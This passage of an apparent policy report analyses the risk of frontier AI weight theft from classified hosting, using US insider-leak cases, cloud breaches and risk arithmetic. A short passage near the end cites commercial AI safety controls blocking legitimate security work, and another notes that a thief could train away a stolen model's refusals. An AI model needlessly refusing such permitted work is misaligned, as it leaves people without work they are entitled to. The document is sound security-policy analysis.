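| AI Action Plan | Standards for high-security AI data centres | Executive policy since July 2025; NIST draft published in 2026 |
| 2026 defence act, section 1513 | Security standards in Pentagon AI contracts | Law since 18 December 2025; depends on the Pentagon's standards |
| 2026 defence act, section 6601 | NSA guidance against theft and sabotage | Law since 18 December 2025 |
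| NSA playbook bills (H.R. 3919 and S. 3202) | A playbook with similar aims | Proposed in 2025, not enacted in early 2026; lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them |
| 2027 defence bills (H.R. 8800 and S. 4784) | Further rules on military AI | Competing House and Senate texts in 2026; proposals until a final act becomes law |
| House amendment of June 2026 | Strategies to protect weights; study of a secure government AI project | Proposed |
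| S. 4656 | Treats the theft of weights as an incident for Pentagon contractors | Introduced in the Senate |

The House and Senate each drafted their own *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the drafts include provisions on autonomous weapons and the purchase of AI. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would have officials prepare strategies to protect model weights and assess the value of a centralised, highly secure project in which the department itself would develop artificial general intelligence. Because the government would develop, host and use the model itself, it would not have to trust an outside company with the weights, but no such company could notice if the weights were poorly protected.

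S. 4656, a bill before the U.S. Congress, deals with what happens after a theft. It covers companies that develop or provide a frontier model to the Pentagon, and its definition of a "covered incident" includes theft of the weights and unauthorised access to them. An integrator that supplies someone else's model would apparently count as a provider. If a thief copied the weights from a classified region, the developer might not know there was anything to report, because only the host and the agency could see the records showing the theft.

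## How secrets have leaked from classified systems

No theft of frontier model weights from a classified system is publicly known. This is only mildly reassuring, because such weights have been on classified systems for a few years at most, and a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet. The closest evidence is the record of people taking other digital secrets from classified systems.

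### The CIA's hacking tools

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The theft behind the leak is the closest parallel to a theft of weights, because the tools were valuable software that the CIA kept on DevLAN, a development network separate from its main one. An internal task force examined what had gone wrong, and a heavily redacted copy of its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) is now public.

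The thief was Joshua Schulte, who wrote tools for the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence and for a time also administered one of its servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* bases its account of the theft on court documents and trial evidence. In April 2016, after managers had moved him to another branch, Schulte used his administrator powers to restore his control of a project he had lost. The centre noticed, warned him and removed administrator rights from all its developers, but an administrator session he had secretly opened earlier still worked.

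On 20 April, after his colleagues had left, he used the session to restore his privileges, break into the backups and copy the centre's archives of tool development. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archives to WikiLeaks from home. The Justice Department does not explain how he got them there, but he probably used a removable drive, since the task force found no effective controls on removable media.

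The task force also found that users shared administrator passwords, that most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, and that nobody monitored what individual users did. It could therefore only estimate that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The difference is about the size of 32 copies of a 1.05-terabyte model.

The CIA did not know about the theft until WikiLeaks announced it. If Schulte had given the files to a foreign state that kept them secret, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's "mission systems", which operational units ran outside the control of the central IT department.

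DevLAN had nevertheless passed its security accreditation, and the task force accepted that it met all the agency's requirements at the time. Congress had told the CIA and other intelligence agencies to apply the national insider-threat standards fully to their Top Secret networks by October 2014, but DevLAN still had no user monitoring eighteen months later. The task force blamed a culture that put building new tools ahead of securing them. An agency that hurries to install each new AI model could make the same mistake, even though the rules on monitoring are now clearer.

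One finding indirectly supports RAND's argument that large files are harder to steal. Final versions of the tools were in a folder called Gold, which held several terabytes, about as much as a frontier model. The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, because it was better protected, its size made it harder to export, and WikiLeaks had published tools for which Gold held newer versions. However, the upper estimate of the theft, 34 terabytes, is more than large enough to include the folder, and the Justice Department later described the theft as covering the entire archive.

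People disagree about how much damage the leak did. A former CIA deputy director called it a "digital Pearl Harbor" at Schulte's trial, and prosecutors put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) describes the leaks as largely inconsequential because most were instruction manuals for old tools. Both could be right, because the agency had to plan for the loss of everything Schulte might have copied, not only what WikiLeaks published.

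### Four other insiders

#### Chelsea Manning

Manning was an army intelligence analyst in Iraq. Her job included downloading reports of military incidents and plotting them on maps, according to an appeal judgment on FindLaw. She had signed a promise to use SIPRNet, the Secret network, only for authorised purposes. The military had made it easy to download files and move them between networks because it wanted its officers to share information quickly, according to Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011).

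From January 2010 Manning copied files to a compact disc and passed them to WikiLeaks. MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014) puts the total at more than 700,000 documents. The Pentagon then disabled copying on nearly 90% of its classified computers, the military news service DVIDS reported. New software would report every write to removable media on the remaining machines in real time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011). Some computers must still be able to write to removable media because staff need to move files between networks. People who bring in model weights are likely to use these machines.

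#### Edward Snowden

Snowden was a contractor who administered computers for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. *Congressional Snowden Report* (Atkinson, 2016) reproduces the declassified text of a House Intelligence Committee review of his case. In July 2012, Snowden began collecting files with two ordinary download tools that administrators were allowed to use. He wrote simple scripts to fetch numbered web pages one after another. He also searched colleagues' network drives and persuaded several of them to give him their login details.

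A fellow administrator noticed how much storage Snowden was using and asked about it. Snowden said he was downloading software updates, which was plausible. His job also involved moving large amounts of data between servers, so his copying did not set off the network's alarms. A loophole in the way his desktop computer was set up let him get the files out. After he changed jobs in 2013, his new desk did not have this set-up, so he drove back to his old building after hours to continue.

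The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) estimates that Edward Snowden took 1.5 million documents, but it is unclear how many he gave to others. Snowden and other critics reject the committee's conclusions, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). The committee did not interview him or question his colleagues directly, which weakens its account of his motives. The committee's description of his methods is more reliable because much of it comes from the NSA's forensic work.

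The House Intelligence Committee thought a few simple measures would have stopped the theft or greatly reduced it: automatic detection of bulk downloading, no removable media for staff who did not need them, and a second person's approval for copying to such media. The NSA planned improvements of this kind, but the committee noted that four were still unfinished in August 2016. That month, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced its number of privileged users or consistently secured its server racks.

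#### Harold Martin

Martin worked as a contractor at several agencies and took classified material home for almost two decades. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* says he kept paper and digital files in his house and car. CyberScoop's *Former NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for theft of government info* puts the total at up to 50 terabytes. The judge acknowledged at sentencing that there was no evidence Martin had meant to pass anything on, according to DW's *Ex-NSA contractor jailed over stolen data* (2019). One person can therefore take far more data out of classified buildings than a frontier model contains, at least over many years.

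#### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira maintained classified computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, which gave him access to JWICS, the Top Secret network. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that many staff treated access to the system as permission to read anything on it. Teixeira posted secrets on Discord, a chat platform, first as typed text and later as photographs of documents he had taken home. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* puts the number of documents in the hundreds.

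His unit had no controls to monitor printing, and on night shifts he could be alone for hours. Colleagues knew of as many as four suspicious incidents, including one when he copied intelligence onto a sticky note. His superiors told him to stop, but three people who knew they had to report the full details to security officials did not. Some in the unit feared that those officials would overreact.

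#### The five cases compared

| Insider | Access | Taken | Way out | Time before discovery | How it came to light | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | Analyst on SIPRNet | Over 700,000 documents | Compact disc | Under five months | A hacker she had confided in reported her | Limits on copying to discs |
| Snowden | Administrator, later analyst, at the NSA | About 1.5 million documents | Removable media | Nearly 11 months | Publication | A second person's approval for copying |
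| Martin | Contractor at several agencies | Up to 50 terabytes | Carried home on paper and in digital form | Nearly 20 years | An FBI investigation | Not stated; presumably checks at the exit |
| Schulte | Developer and former administrator at the CIA | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | Probably a removable drive | Ten and a half months | Publication | User monitoring and control of removable media |
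| Teixeira | Computer technician on JWICS | Hundreds of documents | Typed text and printed pages | About 15 months | Documents spread online | Print monitoring and prompt reporting |

No network alarm is known to have exposed any of the five. But in three cases colleagues or managers had noticed something wrong beforehand: Snowden's use of storage, Schulte's abuse of his privileges and Teixeira's reading of classified material. In Schulte's case, they took a precaution that missed an open session. In the other two, they accepted an innocent explanation or dealt with the problem informally.

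Agencies were also slow to learn from one another in these cases. The Pentagon was restricting removable media by early 2011, but Snowden was still able to use it in 2012 and 2013 at the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The CIA's DevLAN still had no effective controls on removable media in 2016.

### Attacks from outside

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware, Agent.btz, copied itself onto other drives connected to infected machines, and those drives carried it to computers with no internet connection. It spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems of US Central Command. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the flash drive.

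Agent.btz could collect information and try to send it out, but there is no public proof that its makers received any classified files. Stealing weights this way would be much harder than stealing documents, because the malware would have to move about a terabyte on flash drives, and their owners might notice the drives were full. It could more easily steal an administrator's password for an accomplice to use. The Pentagon banned flash drives from November 2008 to February 2010. During the ban, Manning copied her first large sets of files onto a disc.

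Starting in August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools. The best known, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In May 2017, a month after its publication, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malware that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

Nobody has publicly established where the group got the tools. The Washington Examiner's *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to nine years in prison for stealing secret documents* (2019) reports that Martin came under suspicion, but prosecutors never charged him with passing the tools on. The NSA has to take its tools off classified networks to use them against foreign targets, so the thief may have copied them from a computer outside those networks. The leak is therefore weak evidence about the security of classified systems, but better evidence of how quickly criminals can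 put a government's software to use. Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw before the leak, whereas no developer can release a fix for stolen weights.

### Failures by cloud companies

Government agencies were responsible for the networks in the cases above. But companies operate most classified cloud regions, and the public evidence about those companies' failures comes from less sensitive systems.

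In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary, through Microsoft's commercial cloud. They had a digital key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which let users into their accounts, so they could forge tokens for other people's mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, reported in 2024 that the hackers had reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

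The State Department discovered the intrusion about a month after it began, using detailed logs it had paid for and an alert it had written itself. Microsoft had not noticed. The board judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

The emails were unclassified, and the board did not report any breach of a classified region. A commercial signing key should not work in a closed region that has its own login system. But Microsoft, which also hosts frontier models for the intelligence agencies, could not explain how it lost one of its most valuable keys. A host could similarly lose the key to a developer's encrypted weights.

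In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the Pentagon. The engineers had no direct access, so they sent instructions to "digital escorts", US workers with clearances, who entered the commands for them. Some escorts told ProPublica that they lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said within days that it would stop using engineers in China for this work.

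Microsoft's escort arrangement covered unclassified systems at Impact Levels 4 and 5. ProPublica found no theft through it, and Microsoft's classified regions are staffed by cleared Americans. Still, the arrangement shows a weakness in any rule that requires a second person's approval. An escort who does not understand the commands could approve copying a weight file as routine maintenance.

None of these incidents is known to have reached a company-run classified region. The five insiders and Agent.btz affected classified government networks, the two Microsoft cases involved unclassified systems, and the source of the Shadow Brokers' tools is unknown. Amazon opened the first such region for the intelligence agencies in 2014, so these regions are much newer than the government's own networks. Their operators also have commercial reasons not to disclose a failure, and the government can classify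 the details.

### How a weight file differs from documents

Many thousands of people could read some of the documents that Manning and Snowden took. Far fewer people can open a weight file on a well-run system, so fewer could steal it. But most of them are administrators, and Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all maintained computers as part of their jobs.

Snowden spent months searching for files, and each search was a chance for someone to notice him. A thief who wants model weights needs only one set of files, whose location the administrators know, and does not have to read them or choose which to take. Schulte's theft was more like this, since the tools were together in the backups and he copied them in an evening.

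A single page of a secret report can be valuable, whereas a thief needs nearly all of a model's weights. The thief also cannot carry them out on paper, as Teixeira did with documents, because a model with 1.05 trillion weights would fill more than a billion pages at 1,000 numbers a page. Stealing them takes a drive or a network connection, so controls on removable media should protect weights better than they protect documents, which people can also photograph or memorise.

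Weights also keep their value longer than some secrets. Troop positions may be out of date within days, and a hacking tool loses much of its value once the software company fixes the flaw. A stolen model is most valuable until better ones replace it, which may take several months. Snowden and Schulte each went undiscovered for more than ten months, long enough that a thief could get most of the benefit of a frontier model before anyone knew it had been stolen.

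Someone who stole weights for a state might go undiscovered for longer than Snowden and Schulte did. Both men wanted journalists or WikiLeaks to publish their files, and publication exposed the thefts. A state that stole weights could run the model in its own data centres without telling anyone. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed US secrets to Cuba for about 16 years before her arrest in 2001.

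The motives for leaking weights would probably differ too. Snowden said he wanted to expose illegal surveillance, and Teixeira wanted to impress friends online. Weights are just numbers, so they offer little to either kind of leaker, although someone who opposed secret AI development might still publish them. Money is a stronger motive, because a rival company or foreign government could use the weights immediately.

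### Why the record gives no yearly probability

Calculating a yearly probability of theft would require knowing how many thefts occurred and how many comparable systems were at risk for how long, and neither figure is public.

The count of thefts is too low because it leaves out those that nobody detected and those that agencies discovered but kept secret. The CIA task force's admission about the agency's mission systems suggests that many thefts could have gone undetected. But the list of famous failures also makes classified systems look worse than they are, because nobody publishes a list of the networks that have never had a serious theft. There may be hundreds of these for every network like DevLAN.

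These cases can't support a reliable estimate of the risk from insiders. Five well-known insiders came to light between 2010 and 2023, when about four million Americans held security clearances. If everyone with a clearance were equally likely to steal, a group of 20 administrators would produce such a thief about once in 500,000 years. That rate is far too low, because it counts only famous cases and treats a clerk with no access to servers like an administrator whom foreign spies are trying to recruit. An estimate based on DevLAN alone would be too high, because that one network lost much of what it held.

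Agencies tightened their controls after most of these leaks, so the old cases may overstate how easy the same theft would be today. But attackers may be willing to spend more to steal a frontier model than to steal most sets of documents. Better figures, such as how often inspectors found unexplained copies or unmonitored administrators, would have to come from the agencies' own audits, and agencies rarely publish those results.

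## Whether a classified copy raises or lowers the risk of theft

Nobody outside government can say how likely a theft from a classified system is. But simple arithmetic shows that a classified copy's effect on the total risk of theft depends mainly on whether it replaces another copy or is an additional one.

### The arithmetic

Let p be the chance that someone steals the weights from one particular place within a year. The chance that nobody does is 1 − p. If thefts at different places are independent, the chance that every copy stays safe is the product of these numbers. The chance that a thief gets at least one copy is therefore:

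1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

One theft is enough to lose control of the model.

All the risks in the following examples are invented. Suppose the yearly risk is 5% at the developer and 1% at each classified site.

| Where the copies are | Chance that a thief gets at least one in a year |
|---|---|
| Developer only | 5% |
| Developer and one classified site | 5.95% |
| Developer and four classified sites | 8.7% |
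| One classified site only | 1% |

The second row, for example, is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99. The classified site's risk of theft is a fifth of the developer's, but adding the site still raises the total risk by almost a percentage point. Its guards and vetting don't protect the developer's copy, which a thief can attack as before.

Adding a safer site lowers the total risk of theft only if someone deletes a copy at a weaker site, or if the arrangement makes a weaker site safer. The developer's own risk would have to fall from 5% to 4.04% to offset the first classified site, and to 1.1% to offset four. Six classified sites would have a combined risk of 5.9%, so no improvement at the developer could bring the total back to 5%.

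Deleting a copy other than the developer's can also lower the total risk. If an agency had been using a copy in a government-only cloud with a 2% risk of theft, and the host deleted that copy after moving the agency to a classified region, the total would drop from 6.9% to 5.95%.

The 1% also has to include the risk to every copy the deployment creates. If the risk is 0.2% in the classified region but 2% on the unclassified staging server that handled the delivery, the deployment adds a risk of 2.2%. The developer's 5% likewise covers several copies. Even RAND's third security level allows separate copies for training, research and production.

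The record of past thefts does little to help in choosing realistic figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Suppose five developers had each kept frontier weights for three years without a theft. Each developer's yearly risk could still be as high as 18%, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of no thefts. This calculation also assumes that every theft became public.

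### Relaxing the assumptions

#### Shared operators and software

Thefts at different sites are not fully independent, because the same companies often run both commercial and classified clouds on similar software. But if the risk at each site stays the same, this cannot make the total risk much worse. If the risk is 5% at the developer and 1% at each of four other sites, the chance that at least one copy is stolen cannot exceed the sum of these risks, 9%. Shared flaws bring that chance down towards 5%, because one flaw then exposes several copies at once, and losing five copies is little worse than losing one.

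Shared software can raise the individual risks. RAND notes that attackers put more effort into finding flaws in widely used software because they can reuse each flaw against many targets with little extra work. It considers common AI software, such as NVIDIA's CUDA and the PyTorch library, unlikely to be secure. Each additional site that runs this software makes a flaw in it more useful to attackers. If their extra effort raised each individual risk by half, the total risk would be at least 7.5%, even if the same flaw caused every theft.

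#### Attackers who choose the weakest site

An attacker who can make only one attempt, and who knows that the developer is the weakest site, will attack there, so the classified copy adds no risk. But attackers also take the opportunities they have. A foreign intelligence service with an informant inside an American agency would probably use that informant, even if the agency's security is better on average than the developer's.

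Attackers may also switch targets when a developer improves its defences. If the developer cut its own risk of theft to 0.5%, the classified site would become the easier target, and its risk would probably rise above 1%.

#### Sites that attract attackers

Foreign spies already try to get into classified facilities to steal documents, and model weights give them another reason to do so. The Foundation for American Innovation expects both states and insiders to target frontier data centres because so much value is concentrated there. A classified region that stores several developers' models next to military secrets would be an even more tempting target.

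If this attention doubled the classified site's risk to 2%, adding the site would raise the total risk to 6.9%, but moving the only copy there would still be much safer than leaving it with the developer. Moving the copy lowers the risk as long as the classified site is safer than the one it replaces, so in this example the move would help even if the classified site's true risk were almost five times the 1% estimate.

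Classified systems may not be that much safer, since Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in some of them within hours. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner went further and said Mythos broke into almost all of them, a claim he attributed to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA). Foreign models may soon be able to find such flaws too. The think tank IFP has published a proposal predicting that AI will also help attackers with fewer resources.

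#### Late discovery

The formula counts a theft the same whether the developer discovers it the next day or never. But a thief who goes unnoticed can come back for the next version. The developer has no logs from the classified site, so it depends on the host or the agency to notice a theft and report it.

Suppose the chance of a theft in a given year is 5% at the developer's site and 1% at the classified site. If a thief at the developer takes one version of the model before being caught, while a thief at the classified site stays for a year and takes four, the average losses would be 0.05 and 0.04 versions a year. Theft would be one-fifth as likely at the classified site, but the site would lose almost as many versions.

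### The case that classified hosting protects weights

The developers' own security is not very good. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that concluded that neither existing data centres nor AI companies could stop a state from stealing weights. If that is still true, the risk of theft from the developer may be well above 5%, and a copy in a classified region increases the total risk by a smaller proportion.

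Vetted staff and counter-intelligence protect the classified copy directly, and could also protect the developer's copy if agencies share what they know. If an agency learns that a foreign service is trying to recruit an engineer, it could warn the company, and cleared employees could attend briefings on methods that are not public. President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 promotes partnerships with companies to protect American AI from foreign threats, according to Gokmen (2026), *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*.

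This is the most plausible way for an additional copy to offset the theft risk it adds. In the example, that would require cutting the developer's own risk by about a fifth, which one good warning about a spy in the company might achieve.

However, a developer can get much of this help without handing over its weights. An agency can warn any company about a spy without being its customer, and much of the remaining work requires no secret knowledge. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, and says a developer could introduce them in stages within six to twelve months. Any controls the developer would have adopted anyway are not a benefit of classified hosting.

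Some help does depend on a classified contract, because a company generally needs a government sponsor to get a facility clearance. Even then, cleared employees may find it hard to use what they learn. For example, they can ask an uncleared colleague to replace a particular supplier but can't tell her why.

#### Keeping the most dangerous models only in secure sites

A classified copy would reduce the risk of theft most if it replaced all other copies. A developer that considered a model too dangerous to release could keep it only in a highly secure facility and delete the rest.

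In 2024 RAND wrote that its highest security level was not yet achievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites at that level and says they can be built today with proven technology. The sites would divide the system into strictly separated parts, connect them with one-way links and use mathematical proofs to check critical components. They would have few connections and fixed software, and few people could enter. These limits make them unsuitable for most uses, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The sites are still designs, and nobody has shown publicly that a working one can withstand an attack by a state.

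A developer would normally train the model in its own data centre first. If the weights spent three months there at 5% a year and the remaining nine months in the classified site at 1% a year, the risk over the first year would be about 2%. That is well below 5% but twice the risk for a model that was always in the classified site. The 2% estimate also assumes that the developer finds and deletes every intermediate version saved during training.

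The developer would also have to give up selling the model to the public, and most of its researchers could no longer study it. Few companies would accept this voluntarily, and the government has not required it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a classified category of "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA controls. But National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* reports that participation is voluntary and that the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

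A developer that also sells a model commercially has to keep copies outside the classified network, so almost every classified deployment described publicly so far has probably added a copy of the weights rather than moved the only one. Agencies want a model on their own network to protect their data, and *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped AI for the same reason.

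### The case that it adds unwatched copies

RAND says many other protections depend on keeping weights in a limited number of monitored systems. It also warns that a thief can take an extra, less secure copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive. For example, attackers broke into a less secure environment, separate from Uber's live service, where the company kept backups of user data.

The two known leaks of leading models support this advice, since both began with copies that the developer had given to outsiders. Meta had sent its model to approved researchers before it appeared online in 2023, and Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak on an employee of an early customer. These leaks are better evidence about careless sharing than about classified regions, because neither developer had relied on a guarded building and vetted staff to protect the leaked copy.

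*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a different reason to have few copies. If countries agreed to limit what AI systems may do, inspectors would have to monitor every running copy. The paper therefore suggests confining weights to a few physical locations whose security another party can verify. A classified site would be one of the hardest places for foreign inspectors to enter.

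VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as writing in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models beyond itself and Microsoft. Los Alamos has since received a copy of o3, and the June 2026 memorandum is likely to add more operators. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, agencies must adapt AI from many suppliers and share what they build with one another. Their contracts must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system in use. A developer that learned of a weakness at one site therefore could not switch off its copies at the others.

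Supporters of classified hosting can reply that the security of each site matters more than the number of sites. Thiergart and colleagues do not require a single copy. Their draft confines each protected enclave for weights to one building but allows the wider secure network to connect several facilities. In the invented example, cutting the risk at each of the four classified sites from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the total from 8.7% to about 5.4%. Removing all four sites would reduce the risk only slightly more, and the agencies would lose their models.

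#### More guards

Research on nuclear security gives some reason to doubt that weights are safer when the developer, the host and the agency all help guard them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could reduce security, because a single failure can defeat several protections at once, people may leave the work to one another, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

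Similarly, an agency might assume that the host is checking who reads the weight files, while the host watches only for leaks of documents. Either might approve a risky change because it trusts the air gap. Each organisation also adds people who could become insider threats.

The evidence for Sagan's argument is mixed. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three effects. A reply to Sagan, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that his arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still make a plant much safer. For weights, a contract that names who must check the access records would deal with the most obvious of these problems.

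#### Slow patching

Updates have to cross the air gap, so a classified system may keep a known flaw for longer than a commercial one. RAND suggests that live systems should get critical security updates within seven days at its third security level, within 21 days at the second, and within up to a month in difficult cases at the first. A classified region that took six weeks to scan, test and install a patch would miss even the most lenient deadline. It isn't publicly known how long these regions take.

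The air gap partly makes up for the delay in patching, because an attacker on the internet cannot reach an unpatched flaw. It doesn't help against an insider or malware carried in on a drive. For example, if a flaw lets ordinary users gain administrator rights, everyone on the network could try to exploit it until the host installs the patch.

### What a stolen copy would be worth

Some thefts can do much more damage than others, so the number of stolen copies is an incomplete measure of risk. A better measure is the chance of each theft multiplied by the harm it would do.

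Suppose, again with invented figures, that a current commercial model is worth 100 to a thief and the annual risk of theft from the developer is 5%. The expected loss at the developer is then 5 a year. A classified site with a 1% annual risk adds 0.25 to that loss, or 5%, if it holds an old model that is now worth 25. It adds 2, or 40%, if it holds a current model that has loosened safeguards and is worth 200.

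Installing new models quickly gives agencies better tools but also increases what a thief can gain. A stolen model has less commercial value once better ones are for sale, but it may be nearly as dangerous, because a model that can help someone make a weapon keeps that ability after its successor comes out.

A variant that refuses less, such as Claude Gov, could be more useful to a thief than the commercial version. Government users have good reasons to want one. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) describes how safety controls on commercial AI services blocked Hugging Face's security team from analysing an attack on its servers in July 2026. The team used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The example is fair, though Ondrejka has a commercial interest in looser rules because his company sells AI software to the military.

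A classified variant that refuses fewer requests may be worth only somewhat more to a thief than the commercial weights. People who want a model that will discuss attack code can already download one, though it is probably less capable than the best proprietary models. A skilled thief who had stolen the commercial weights could also train away many of the refusals. The ready-made variant would save a state a little work and would be more useful to a criminal group without AI engineers.

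People can also get a model's abilities without stealing its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were using distillation, training their own models on the answers of American ones. A company that has copied much of a commercial model's ability this way gains less from stealing its weights. But outsiders cannot send questions to a model that runs only on classified networks. If that model has abilities the commercial version lacks, someone who wants them may have to steal the weights or recruit a user.

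An agency could avoid part of the problem by using open models for work that needs few refusals and saving proprietary ones for work that needs the best performance. Nobody would need to steal the open weights unless the agency had trained them further on classified data.

### Replacing the invented figures

Better estimates would require four kinds of data.

The simplest figure is the number of copies, including those on backup tapes, staging servers and test systems. It would be most useful alongside the number of organisations that hold a readable copy. If the government agreed, a developer could publish a range for its classified deployments without naming any site. OpenAI came close to this in a 2023 statement by naming the only two companies that had the weights.

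Hosts and agencies have access logs that would show how many people can read the whole weight file and how often someone has done so without a recorded reason. They could give these totals to the Pentagon's inspector general, who has already reported publicly on privileged users at the NSA.

Red-team tests, in which a host or agency hires people to attack its own system, come closest to measuring the risk directly. For its fourth security level, RAND calls for repeated automated and manual attempts to get the weights out. But a handful of tests would leave much uncertainty. Even if testers failed 20 times in a row, the true chance of success could be as high as 14% per attempt. To turn that into a yearly risk, officials would also have to estimate how many serious attempts foreign services make each year.

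Incident notices to developers would show whether and how quickly hosts report suspicious access to weights. Each developer could publish the number of notices it received and the average delay. A count of zero could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody told the developer. The contract would have to require notices, and cleared auditors would have to check them against the logs.

The government may resist publishing any of this, because details about particular sites would help attackers. It does not plan to release even its framework for assessing the cyber risks of frontier models, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Totals across all sites, published after a year's delay, would reveal much less to an attacker and still help estimate the risk.

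Independent examiners could help monitor classified copies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would place them inside AI developers. There they could count the copies a developer had delivered, but they would need clearances and a right to inspect the hosts to see what happened to those copies afterwards.
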